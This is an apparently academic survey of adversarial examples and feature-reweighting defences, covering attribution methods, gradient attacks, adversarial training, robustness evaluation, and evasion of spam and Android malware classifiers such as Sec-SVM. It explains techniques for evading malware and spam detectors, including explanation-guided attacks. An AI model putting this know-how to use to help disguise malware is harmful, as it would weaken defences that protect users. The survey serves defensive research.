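# Explaining adversarial vulnerability by feature contribution, and reweighting features as a defence

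## Adversarial examples, feature attributions and feature weights

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. For example, an image classifier may mislabel an image after the attacker makes changes to the pixels that nobody can see, and a spam filter may let through an advertisement after the sender adds a few harmless words. Research on the problem began with spam filters in the early 2000s and grew quickly from about 2013, when researchers found the same weakness in deep neural networks.

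Feature attribution is a separate line of work. An attribution is a score for how much one feature contributed to one decision of a model. A feature can be any unit we can trace the decision to, such as a word, a pixel, a region of an image, or a neuron or channel inside the model. A channel is one of the parallel feature maps produced by a convolutional layer, the usual building block of image networks.

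Together the two lines of work suggest a defence. If an attack works mainly through a few features, attribution should identify them, and the defender can then reweight the features by lowering the influence of those few on the output or raising the influence of others. Masking is the case where a feature's weight is set to zero. The reliability of such a defence depends on what the attribution score measures and how thoroughly people have tried to break the defence.

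### Threat models

A threat model states the attacker's goal, what the attacker may change and by how much, and what the attacker knows. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, treat the threat model as part of the defence, because a claim of robustness can't be falsified without one. The attacker may want to cause any wrong answer or a particular one. A malware author, for example, wants a malicious program to be classified as benign and has no use for the opposite error.

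For the size of the change, researchers usually fix a distance between the original input $x$ and the altered input $x'$ and require it to stay below some $\epsilon$. Three distances are in common use:

- the number of features changed ($\ell_0$), which suits yes-or-no features such as the presence of a word;
- the largest change to any one feature ($\ell_\infty$), under which every pixel may move but none by more than $\epsilon$;
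- the Euclidean distance ($\ell_2$), the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which the attacker may spend on a few features or spread over many.

On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual $\ell_\infty$ limit is 8/255, or eight steps on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. A common Euclidean limit on the same images is 0.5. Each image has 3,072 values, and changing all of them by 8/255 gives a Euclidean distance of about 1.74, well above the 0.5 limit. A defence that works under one limit may therefore fail under the other.

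None of these limits closely matches real attacks. A malware author, for example, can change a program a great deal as long as it still does its harm. Carlini and colleagues concede the mismatch, but defend the simple limits on the grounds that a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

A white-box attacker knows the model completely, while a black-box attacker sees only its outputs. Computer security took from cryptography the rule of assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works. The defender may keep a small secret, such as a key or fresh random numbers, if it is easy to replace. For a defence built on attributions, the rule means assuming that the attacker knows which attribution method the defender runs and how the defender turns its scores into weights.

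### How attribution methods assign contributions

The simplest case is a linear model, which computes a score

$$f(x) = b + \sum_i w_i x_i .$$

Here feature $i$ contributes its weight times its value, $w_i x_i$. If a spam filter gives the word "prize" a weight of 2 and the word occurs three times, the word contributes 6 points to the score. The contributions and the constant $b$ add up exactly to the score.

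A deep network has no single weight for each feature, because the effect of one pixel depends on the others. Attribution methods provide various substitutes for such a weight. Below, $f$ is the score for the class in question, and $x'$ is a baseline, an input that represents the absence of features (for images, often a black image).

Input gradients measure how fast the score changes when one feature moves a little:

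$$g_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i} .$$

Multiplying the gradient by the input gives gradient×input, $x_i \, g_i$. For a linear model, this is again weight times value. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) derives it as a first-order approximation to the difference between the scores at $x$ and at an all-zero input.

Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

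$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

The scores sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice the method needs 20 to 300 evaluations of the network.

Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games. They average a feature's effect over all the orders in which the $n$ features could switch from baseline to actual value:

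$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big],$$

where $N$ is the set of all features and $f(S)$ is the score when only the features in $S$ have their actual values. The exact sum is out of reach for an image with thousands of pixels, so SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a family of methods built on this formula, mostly relies on approximations.

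LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes many altered copies $z$ of the input, with some words or image patches switched off, and fits a simple linear model $g$ to the network's answers:

$$\min_g \sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z)\big)^2 + \Omega(g) .$$

The factor $\pi_x(z)$ gives more say to copies close to the original, $\Omega(g)$ penalises complicated explanations, and the coefficients of $g$ are the attributions.

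Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) works on the channels of a convolutional layer and produces a coarse heatmap of image regions. It averages the gradient over each channel $A^k$ to get a weight $\alpha_k$, then adds up the weighted channels and keeps the positive part:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big),$$

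where $Z$ is the number of positions in the channel and ReLU sets negative values to zero.

Attribution methods differ much less on linear models. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that, for a smooth enough model, any attribution that meets three common axioms equals gradient×input plus a remainder, which is zero when the model is linear. For other models, the methods can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to the first number, while Shapley values assign one half to each. Yet setting the second number to zero also reduces the output to zero, even though Integrated Gradients gives that number a score of zero.

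In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) compared Integrated Gradients, gradient×input and three related methods. They proved that, unless the model behaves linearly, each of the five mispredicts the effect of removing at least one group of features. So a defender who masks ten features at once cannot, in general, expect the output to fall by the sum of their scores.

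### Contribution and sensitivity

"Which feature contributed most?" and "which feature is easiest to exploit?" are different questions. Ancona and colleagues show the difference with a linear model that predicts total capital after ten years from two investments:

$$C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2 .$$

If an investor puts \$100,000 into the first and \$1,000 into the second, the total is \$115,000. The first investment contributes \$105,000 of this and the second \$10,000 (the paper misprints the latter as \$1,000), but the second has the larger gradient. The comparison below includes the effect of some changes that an attacker might make.

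| | First investment | Second investment |
|---|---|---|
| Amount invested | \$100,000 | \$1,000 |
| Gradient | 1.05 | 10 |
| Contribution to the total | \$105,000 | \$10,000 |
| Effect of changing the amount by \$100 | \$105 | \$1,000 |
| Effect of changing the amount by 1% | \$1,050 | \$100 |
| Effect of removing the investment | \$105,000 | \$10,000 |

An attacker who can change each amount by up to \$100 has the most effect by changing the second investment, even though it contributed little, while one who can delete an investment has the most effect by deleting the first. So the gradient is the better guide when the attacker can change each feature only by a small fixed amount, as with pixels, and the contribution is the better guide when the attacker can remove features. Contributions don't show the effect of adding a feature, because a word that is absent from an email contributes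 nothing to the filter's score, whatever its weight.

In non-linear models, a feature can contribute nothing to the output and still have the largest gradient. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) uses the function $\sin(X_1) + \cos(X_2)$ as an example. At the point (0, 0) the output is 1, and all of it comes from $\cos(X_2)$. But the gradient is 1 for $X_1$ and 0 for $X_2$, so a small change to $X_1$ has the larger effect. Contributions are also measured in units of the output, while gradients are measured in units of output per unit of input. For this reason, *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) rejects plain gradients as attributions of individual effects.

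Plain gradients do show how an attacker can change a prediction, though. Liu, Du and colleagues (2020) point out in the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* that a small step in the direction opposite to the gradient used to explain a class score lowers that score fastest. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient that an attacker follows is the same vector multiplied by a negative number.

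Contribution and exploitation coincide in one case. If the clean input is the baseline, the contribution of feature $i$ in a linear model is $w_i(x'_i - x_i)$, where $x'$ now denotes the adversarial example, and this is exactly the part of the damage done through that feature. Computing it requires both versions of the input, which a researcher may have. A deployed system has only the altered version, so it must use a substitute, such as an average over earlier attacks. Attributions can also be wrong, or the attacker may have manipulated them. How well an attribution reflects what the model used is usually called its faithfulness.

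### Where a defender can change the weights

In a linear model, the influence of a feature with value $x_i$ can be written as $m_i w_i x_i$, where $w_i$ is the learned weight and $m_i$ is a multiplier that the defender controls. Reweighting can take place at three points.

During training, the defender can change the learning procedure to produce different weights, for example by penalising reliance on certain features. After training, the defender can edit the finished model by setting each $m_i$ once, so the same multipliers apply to every input. A multiplier on a neuron or channel works the same way. At test time, the defender can compute $m_i$ afresh for each input, for example by running an attribution method and masking whatever scores highest.

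The last option is the most flexible and the hardest to test. Changing the input also changes the multipliers, so an attacker may be able to steer the mask towards harmless features. A rule such as "mask everything above a threshold" also has no useful gradient at the threshold, which can make an attack program fail even if the model is no more robust. Even for a fixed linear model, which features to turn down depends on how much the attacker can change the input.

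### Basic attacks and adversarial training

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the simplest attack under an $\ell_\infty$ limit. It moves every feature by the full $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss $L$, the quantity that training tries to make small:

$$x_{\mathrm{adv}} = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $y$ for the correct label. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), who proposed it in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained its success by addition. In a linear model with $n$ features and weights of average size $m$, the attack shifts the score by $\epsilon m n$. Each change may be tiny, but the total grows with the number of features. Their logistic regression model for telling handwritten 3s from 7s made 1.6% errors on clean images and 99% on attacked ones, at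 $\epsilon = 0.25$ on a brightness scale of 0 to 1.

By that arithmetic, masking a few features does little if the weights are of similar size. Each feature then carries a similar share of the attack, so masking a tenth of them removes about a tenth of the damage. Masking can do much more only where the weights are uneven or the attacker can change only a few features. Researchers dispute how far the linear account holds for deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks are markedly less linear in the FGSM direction than in a random one, which contradicts the account's main assumption.

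Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step many times with a smaller step size $\alpha$ and, after each step, returns the result to the permitted region ($\Pi$):

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built adversarial training around this attack. At every stage of learning, PGD looks for the worst permitted change $\delta$ to each training input, and the model then learns from the altered inputs:

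$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\Big],$$

with $\mathcal{S}$ the set of changes that the threat model allows.

Adversarial training is itself a form of feature reweighting, though it does not use explanations. The analysis by Goodfellow and colleagues implies that, for logistic regression, the worst $\ell_\infty$ attack reduces the margin by $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. Training against the attack therefore shrinks the weights of features that improve classification too little to offset this loss. A defence that uses attributions needs evidence that it adds a benefit beyond adversarial training.

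### What a test of a defence can show

Clean accuracy is the share of correct answers on unaltered inputs, and robust accuracy is the share under a stated attack. Robust accuracy is always an upper bound on accuracy under the strongest possible attack, because the attack used may miss adversarial examples that a better one would find.

With perturbations limited to 8 out of 255, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had an accuracy of 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% with 20 steps. The same architecture trained only on natural images reached 95.2% on clean ones, so adversarial training reduced clean accuracy. Networks trained only on FGSM examples with a large $\epsilon$ showed no robustness to PGD, because they had overfitted to the narrow set of examples that FGSM generates.

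A defence may also look strong because it makes gradients useless to the attack, which is called gradient masking. Adversarial examples still exist, but gradient-based attacks no longer find them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on this effect. They broke six of these completely and one partially, while staying within the limits set by the original papers. Where a defence contained a step with no usable gradient, they ran the step unchanged in the forward pass and used a smooth approximation of it to compute the gradient. The same method applies to a thresholded attribution mask.

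Their list of warning signs can help any reader of a defence paper. Something is wrong if a one-step attack beats a many-step attack, if a black-box attack beats a white-box one, or if random guessing finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks missed. The attack's success rate should also rise as the limit on the perturbation loosens, and reach 100% when there is no limit. They found no sign of the problem in two defences, one of which was adversarial training.

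*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning, to make weak testing harder to excuse. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different loss functions. The third searches for the smallest change that alters the decision, and the fourth, Square Attack, is a random search that uses no gradients. An input counts as broken if any of the four succeeds. On 49 published models without random components, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but one case, and the gap exceeded ten percentage points in 13. One model's accuracy was 89.48% under the first attack but 0% under the full set.

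Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a "minimal test", and it is still only that, although it remains a popular benchmark, as *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) notes. In *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) assembled sets of attacks automatically and lowered the best known robustness figure for 29 of 45 leading defences.

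A fixed set of attacks does not include adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence. Against an attribution-based mask, an adaptive attacker would try to fool the classifier and mislead the attribution at the same time. Carlini and colleagues consider an evaluation without adaptive attacks very limited in use, because existing attacks were tuned against older defences. Even a paper's own adaptive tests may be inadequate. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) documents successful attacks on thirteen published defences, but acknowledges that some of the underlying techniques might still help in another form.

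Adversarial training has held up better than most defences. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes it as empirically robust, but adds that it scales poorly with model size, does not generalise across threat models and lowers accuracy on unperturbed inputs.

When a defence that uses explanations achieves good robustness, an ablation is still needed to show whether the explanations contributed. An ablation removes one part of a method to measure how much that part contributed. If masking randomly chosen features protects the model as well as masking those with the highest attributions, the attributions have added nothing.

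## Spreading weight across features in spam and malware filters

Spam filtering is the oldest test of whether changing feature weights can protect a classifier. A linear filter blocks an email if its score is above zero, and spammers get past it by misspelling incriminating words or adding words that are common in legitimate mail. *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (Zhang, Chan and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of writing "che@p" for "cheap". These edits work best when the filter depends on few words, because a few changes can then remove or offset most of the evidence.

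Suppose an email contains four suspicious words, so that four yes-or-no features all equal 1. A one-word filter has weights (4, 0, 0, 0) and a constant of −0.5. A four-word filter has weights (1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5) and a constant of −2.5. Both give the email a score of 3.5 and block it. If the spammer deletes the first word, the one-word filter's score falls to −0.5 and the email gets through. The four-word filter's score falls to 2 after one deletion, 0.5 after two and −1 after three, so the spammer has to delete three words to get the email through. The two filters could be equally accurate on ordinary mail, so a test without an attacker would not reveal this difference.

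### Making the weights of a spam filter more even

Globerson and Roweis argued in 2006 that a classifier should not give too much weight to any single feature, because features can change or disappear after training. Kolcz and Teo (2009), in *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness*, pursued the same aim at a conference on email and spam. Feature weighting, in general, means multiplying each feature by a constant $s_i$ before training. This affects the result because training usually includes a penalty on large weights. If the model learns a weight $v_i$ for the rescaled feature $s_i x_i$, the effective weight on the original feature is $w_i = s_i v_i$, and the usual penalty becomes

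$$\sum_i v_i^2 = \sum_i \frac{w_i^2}{s_i^2} .$$

A small $s_i$ makes a large effective weight expensive, so training shifts some of the reliance to other words.

Another way to even out the weights is to average many filters. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2010), in *Multiple classifier systems under attack*, tried two standard techniques on a spam filtering task. Bagging trains each filter on a random sample of the emails, while the random subspace method trains each one on a random subset of the features. If a strong word is missing from half of the subsets, its weight is zero in half of the filters, which lowers its average weight. Those filters have to use other words, so the weaker words gain weight. The average of several linear filters is itself a linear filter, so it takes no more computation to run than a single one. In a journal paper of the same year, *Multiple Classifier Systems for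 Robust Classifier Design in Adversarial Environments*, the three researchers concluded only that their results gave "some hints on the potential usefulness" of such ensembles. A later test on Android malware, described below, gives firmer numbers.

This line of work also produced a measure of evenness. Sort the $d$ weights by absolute size, and let $F(k)$ be the share of the total that the $k$ largest hold. Then

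$$E = \frac{2}{d-1}\Big[d - \sum_{k=1}^{d} F(k)\Big].$$

For the one-word filter every $F(k)$ is 1, so $E = 0$. For the four-word filter the shares are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, so $E = 1$, the highest possible value. A more direct measure is the hardness of evasion, which is the smallest number of changes that gets a malicious sample past the filter, averaged over the samples. On the example email it is 1 for the one-word filter and 3 for the four-word filter. Evenness takes less computation because it requires only the weights, whereas hardness of evasion requires an attack on every sample.

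### Bounded weights for Android malware

Drebin detects malicious Android apps. It reads an app's files without running the app and turns them into yes-or-no features, such as whether the app requests permission to send text messages or contains a particular web address. A linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible gap, then adds up the weights of the features present.

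Malware authors can add features to an app fairly safely, for example by requesting a permission the app never uses or inserting code that never runs. Removing features is harder because the malware still has to work. Making many changes of either kind is difficult without breaking the app or leaving traces, so the threat model assumes a sparse attack, in which the attacker changes a few features as much as possible.

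Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, designed a version of the classifier for this threat model, called Sec-SVM. It keeps the ordinary training objective but puts a lower and an upper limit on every weight:

$$\min_{w,b}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|_2^2 + C\sum_i \max\big(0,\,1 - y_i f(x_i)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w_k^{\mathrm{lb}} \le w_k \le w_k^{\mathrm{ub}} .$$

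Here $y_i$ is +1 for malware and −1 for a benign app, and $C$ sets how heavily errors count. An attacker who changes $K$ yes-or-no features can lower the score by at most the sum of the $K$ largest absolute weights, which is at most $K$ times the largest. Capping the weights therefore limits how much each change can lower the score. It also makes the classifier use many features, some of them redundant, so it is harder to describe than a sparse model with a few decisive features.

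The limits should be tight enough to slow down an attacker but loose enough to preserve detection. Demontis and colleagues chose them by simulating attacks on held-out data. They added the detection rate without an attack to 0.01 times the average detection rate under attacks of increasing size, and picked the limits that maximised this sum. The small factor kept the search from giving up much ordinary accuracy for security.

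They tested the method on 121,329 benign and 5,615 malicious apps, using the 10,000 most discriminating of more than a million features. They allowed each classifier to flag 1% of benign apps by mistake. The comparison included the standard SVM and an ensemble in the style of Kolcz and Teo and of Biggio and colleagues. The ensemble averaged 50 SVMs, each trained on 80% of the training apps and half of the features.

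Without an attack, the ensemble detected the most malware, over 96%, and Sec-SVM was slightly worse than the standard SVM. The largest absolute weight was about 2.5 in the standard SVM, 1 in the ensemble and 0.5 in Sec-SVM. When an attacker knew all the weights, changing two features lowered the standard SVM's detection rate to 60%, while lowering Sec-SVM's that far took fifteen changes. Demontis and colleagues describe this as an improvement of about ten times, although fifteen changes is 7.5 times as many as two.

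These results are less likely than most robustness figures to be inflated by weak attacks, because the strongest attack within the rules is easy to find for a linear model with yes-or-no features. The attacker goes through the features from the largest weight down and flips each one that helps the attack and that they can change.

To evade the standard SVM, the attacker most often added features that are rare in malware, such as permission to use stored credentials. Evading Sec-SVM instead meant mainly removing features common in malware, because the chosen limits left smaller weights on the features that suggest a benign app. Removing features is harder in practice, so the count of fifteen changes may understate the extra effort needed to evade Sec-SVM.

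However, better weights can't make up for poorly chosen features. In a mimicry attack, the malware author copies the features of benign apps without knowing the classifier. After enough changes, the malicious app has almost the same feature values as a benign one, and no set of weights can separate the two. Malware that downloads or decrypts its code while running can evade this kind of analysis altogether. Demontis and colleagues also tried using only features from the app's manifest, the file that lists its permissions and components, because an attacker can't easily remove those features. This version detected significantly less malware even without an attack.

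### The safest weights depend on the attack

Even weights help against sparse attacks, but they can be worse than uneven ones when the attacker may change every feature slightly. For a linear model, this follows from a short derivation. Let the score be $f(x) = b + w \cdot x$, and let the attacker add a change $\delta$ whose size, measured in some norm $\|\cdot\|_p$, is at most $\epsilon$. The score changes by $w \cdot \delta$. Hölder's inequality limits this product:

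$$|w \cdot \delta| \le \|w\|_q \,\|\delta\|_p, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1 .$$

If features can take any value, some $\delta$ always reaches the limit, so the worst case is

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} f(x + \delta) = f(x) - \epsilon\,\|w\|_q .$$

The norm $\|\cdot\|_q$ is called the dual of $\|\cdot\|_p$, so the largest possible loss of score is the attack budget times the dual norm of the weights. If the budget limits the attacker's total change ($\ell_1$), the dual norm is the largest absolute weight, because the attacker does best by changing only the most influential feature. If the budget limits the change to each feature ($\ell_\infty$), the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights, because the attacker can change all the features at once. The Euclidean norm is its own dual.

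The table applies this to the two spam filters, treating the features as numbers that can shift by any amount.

| Limit on the attacker | Largest loss of score | One-word filter | Four-word filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total change at most $\epsilon$ ($\ell_1$) | $\epsilon$ × largest weight | 4$\epsilon$ | 1.5$\epsilon$ |
| Euclidean distance at most $\epsilon$ ($\ell_2$) | $\epsilon$ × Euclidean norm of the weights | 4$\epsilon$ | 3$\epsilon$ |
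| Each feature changes by at most $\epsilon$ ($\ell_\infty$) | $\epsilon$ × sum of absolute weights | 4$\epsilon$ | 6$\epsilon$ |

Both filters start from a score of 3.5. If every feature may shift slightly, the one-word filter withstands shifts of up to 3.5/4 = 0.875, and the four-word filter only 3.5/6 ≈ 0.583. So the four-word filter is weaker against small changes to every feature, even though it took three deletions to defeat instead of one.

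For words that are either present or absent, the first row gives only an upper bound on the loss, because a spammer can delete each word just once. With three deletions, the one-word filter loses 4 points, although the bound is 12. The exact loss is the sum of the deleted words' weights, which gave the earlier counts of one and three deletions.

The conflict grows with the number of features. Among all weight vectors of the same Euclidean length, the one with equal weights has the smallest maximum and the largest sum. With 10,000 features, its maximum is 100 times smaller than that of a vector with a single non-zero weight, and its sum is 100 times larger. Which classifier is safer also depends on the starting score, which may be higher when the classifier uses many features. For a linear model, the quantity to compare is the score divided by the dual norm of the weights.

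The same result shows how to train for a given attack. Putting the worst case into the SVM's loss for one example gives

$$\max\big(0,\; 1 - y f(x) + \epsilon\,\|w\|_q\big),$$

so training against the attack penalises the dual norm. Demontis and colleagues cite a 2009 proof by Xu, Caramanis and Mannor that an SVM with a penalty on its weights is equivalent to an unpenalised SVM trained against worst-case noise. The ordinary SVM penalty corresponds to Euclidean noise. For sparse attacks the matching penalty is on the largest weight, and the limits in Sec-SVM have essentially the same effect. Adversarial training against small changes to every pixel penalises the sum instead, and so tends to make weights sparser.

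In *Secure Kernel Machines against Evasion Attacks*, Russu, Demontis and colleagues (2016) applied the rule to spam and malicious PDF files. They report that choosing the penalty to suit the attack can drastically improve a linear classifier's security, and that treating one kind of error as more serious than the other improves it further. For non-linear SVMs, the choice of kernel, the function that measures how similar two samples are, was crucial. Globerson and Roweis had objected earlier that spreading weight evenly is too generic to make a classifier robust for a particular task. The dual norm supports their objection, since it prescribes even weights for only one type of attack.

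### When removing features helps the attacker

Designers of spam filters routinely dropped features because a smaller vocabulary is faster to process and reduces overfitting, the tendency of a model to learn chance patterns in its training data. Li and Vorobeychik, in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, argued that removing features makes evasion easier. If the filter has a weight for "money" but has dropped "cash", a spammer can write "cash" and make the same offer. They call this feature cross-substitution, which also includes respelling words, such as with a zero in place of the letter "o", and swapping computer commands for others that do the same job under different names.

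Earlier models of the attacker missed this because they counted every changed feature as a cost. Replacing "money" with "cash" removes one feature and adds another, so it costs 2 under a simple count. Li and Vorobeychik group features that can stand in for each other and charge the attacker only for departures from the group:

$$c(x', x^A) = \sum_i \;\min_{j \in F_i \,:\, x^A_j \ne x'_j} a_i\,\big|x'_j - x^A_i\big| .$$

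Here $x^A$ is the spammer's ideal email, $x'$ is its altered version, $F_i$ is the group of features that can replace feature $i$, and $a_i$ is the importance of feature $i$ to the spammer. This formula equals zero for the swap, so a defender who uses the simple count overestimates the difficulty of evasion.

Researchers trained four types of classifier with different numbers of features and attacked each one. For a collection of emails from the company Enron, they used between 5 and 1,000 features. The attacker could query the filter only a limited number of times and would give up if the email had to change too much. The number of features that minimised the error was typically larger with an attacker than without one, even though more features increase the risk of overfitting. Attacks did more damage when the groups of interchangeable features were larger.

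Their first remedy replaces individual words with groups of words, so that a single feature records whether any member of a group, such as "money" or "cash", occurs in the email. This method often beat two existing adversarial learning methods on the Enron data but performed relatively poorly on another spam collection. Their second remedy treats training as a game in which the filter moves first and the spammers respond. Training alternates between fitting the weights and adding the spammers' best responses to the data for the next fit. This approach had lower error than the alternatives on all three datasets tested. Although it includes a penalty that favours sparse weights, its solutions used more features as the simulated attacker was allowed more queries.

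The objection matters for any defence that masks features that attribution singles out. Masking a word that spammers insert to look legitimate makes inserting it useless, but they can freely use a masked word that indicates spam. Before masking a feature, a defender should therefore check which way it pushes the decision and whether other features could take over its role.

Removing features can still be safe if the defender includes the attacker in the selection. Zhang and colleagues choose a subset $\theta$ of features by maximising

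$$G(\theta) + \lambda S(\theta),$$

where $G$ is the expected performance without an attack, $S$ is the hardness of evasion and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Their procedure adds or removes one feature at a time, and at each step it retrains the classifier and simulates attacks for every candidate. That is expensive, but they knew of no way to estimate $S$ without attacking the classifier.

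### Even attributions as a sign of robustness

For non-linear classifiers, the evenness of attributions could replace the evenness of weights. *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (Melis, Scalas and colleagues, 2020) tested whether apps with more even attributions are harder to disguise. If so, a designer could estimate robustness without running computationally intensive attacks, since gradient×input requires only one gradient per app.

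They trained five classifiers on Drebin's features: logistic regression, ridge regression (a linear model that penalises squared weights), a linear SVM, Sec-SVM and a non-linear SVM. One dataset contained apps from 2010 to 2012 and the other, called Tesseract, apps from 2014 to 2016. The attack was a form of PGD that could add features but not remove them. For each app, Melis and colleagues measured robustness as the average of $e^{-\ell}$ over attacks of different sizes, where $\ell$ is the classifier's loss on the altered app. For evenness they used the formula for $E$ given above, with attributions in place of weights, and also a second measure,

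$$E_2 = \frac{1}{m}\,\frac{\sum_i |r_i|}{\max_i |r_i|},$$

where $r_i$ is the attribution of feature $i$ and $m$ the number of attributions considered.

One example is an app from the FakeInstaller family, which sends text messages to premium-rate numbers. In the non-linear SVM, each of the ten most influential features accounted for 3.49% to 10.35% of the total attribution. In Sec-SVM, the range was 3.39% to 3.51%, and an attacker had to add 31 features to evade detection. For an app from another family, Plankton, the two classifiers differed less in how evenly they spread attribution, and the attacker had to add 31 features against the non-linear SVM and 39 against Sec-SVM.

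Evenness and robustness rose together across apps, but much more clearly on the older data. The table gives the rank correlation between robustness and $E$ computed from Integrated Gradients. A value of 1 means the apps are in the same order on both measures, and 0 means no relation.

| Classifier | Apps from 2010–2012 | Apps from 2014–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Ridge regression | 0.47 | 0.26 |
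| Linear SVM | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| Sec-SVM | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| Non-linear SVM | 0.94 | 0.79 |

Gradient×input gives identical results for the four linear classifiers, because the two methods coincide when the baseline is all zeros. The correlation for ridge regression on the newer apps falls to 0.08 with the second evenness measure. Melis and colleagues write that all the correlations on the newer data have p-values below 0.01, but their table lists several of the p-values for ridge regression only as below 0.1.

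Plain gradients did not work for this purpose. In a linear classifier the gradient is the same for every app, so its evenness can't distinguish one app from another. In the non-linear SVM on the newer data, the relation was reversed, and more even gradients tended to go with lower robustness (linear correlation −0.78).

The study's design makes the positive correlations harder to interpret. The attacker only adds features, but absent features contribute nothing to the original app's score, so attributions computed on that app leave out the weights that the attacker will exploit. Most apps lack most of the features useful to the attacker, so with a linear classifier, adding the best twenty probably lowers each app's score by a similar amount. Differences in robustness between apps would then come mainly from their starting scores. Evenly spread attributions may correlate with robustness simply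 because an app with many suspicious features starts further above the threshold.

Evenness would then still indicate which apps are hard to disguise, but Melis and colleagues propose using it to choose among classifiers. They compared average evenness with the detection rate when 1 to 50 features were added, and again found a significant relation for gradient×input and Integrated Gradients. The comparison covers only five types of classifier, one of them built to have even weights. They also suggest penalising uneven attributions in the training objective, which would extend the idea behind Sec-SVM to non-linear models, but they did not test such a penalty.

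### Tracing an evasion to the features that changed

Attributions might also be useful after an attack. If they identified the altered features that caused the misclassification, a defender would know which weights to reduce. Amich and Eshete (2021), in *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks*, checked how well attributions match those features. Of the eight models they attacked, five classified Windows programs by their behaviour when run, two classified them from the contents of the file, and one recognised handwritten digits. The attacker knew which features each model used but not the model itself.

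The researchers ran LIME or SHAP on each altered input and looked at the features the attacker had changed. A change counted as helpful to the attacker if the feature now pointed away from the true class, and as counterproductive if the feature pointed towards that class. On average across the models, 36% of the changes were counterproductive. Only 55% of the adversarial examples both evaded the model and had mostly helpful changes.

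They then used the explanations to improve the attack. The attacker first ran LIME or SHAP on the original input, then altered only the features that supported the true class. Average accuracy under attack across the eight models fell from about 21% to 8%. The table shows five of these models.

| Model | Accuracy under the original attack | Counterproductive changes | Accuracy under the guided attack | Counterproductive changes |
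|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, program behaviour | 21.75% | 38.92% | 0% | 6% |
| Random forest, program behaviour | 18.61% | 60.73% | 0% | 51.31% |
| Boosted decision trees, file contents | 56.06% | 7.47% | 27.16% | 2.69% |
| Deep network, file contents | 12.08% | 4.89% | 11.7% | 2.71% |
| Convolutional network, digits | 33.1% | 49.40% | 24.67% | 43.4% |

The attacker's gain is evidence that the attributions contained real information about the models. But attributions can be misleading about individual changes, as they were for the random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. Amich and Eshete interpreted the random forest's high share of counterproductive changes as a sign of robustness at the level of single features. Yet the original attack reduced its accuracy to 18.61%, and the guided attack reduced it to zero, even though LIME still marked half of the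 changes as counterproductive.

There are at least two possible reasons. The measure counts changes without regard to their size, so a few influential ones could outweigh many small ones in the wrong direction. LIME could also be wrong about the random forest, and Amich and Eshete attribute the counterproductive changes that remained under the guided attack to the limited accuracy and stability of LIME and SHAP. A defender who wants to reduce the weights behind a particular evasion would have to find out which reason applies, for example by restoring the altered features one at a time and checking when the correct decision returns.

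## Robust and non-robust features as an explanation of vulnerability

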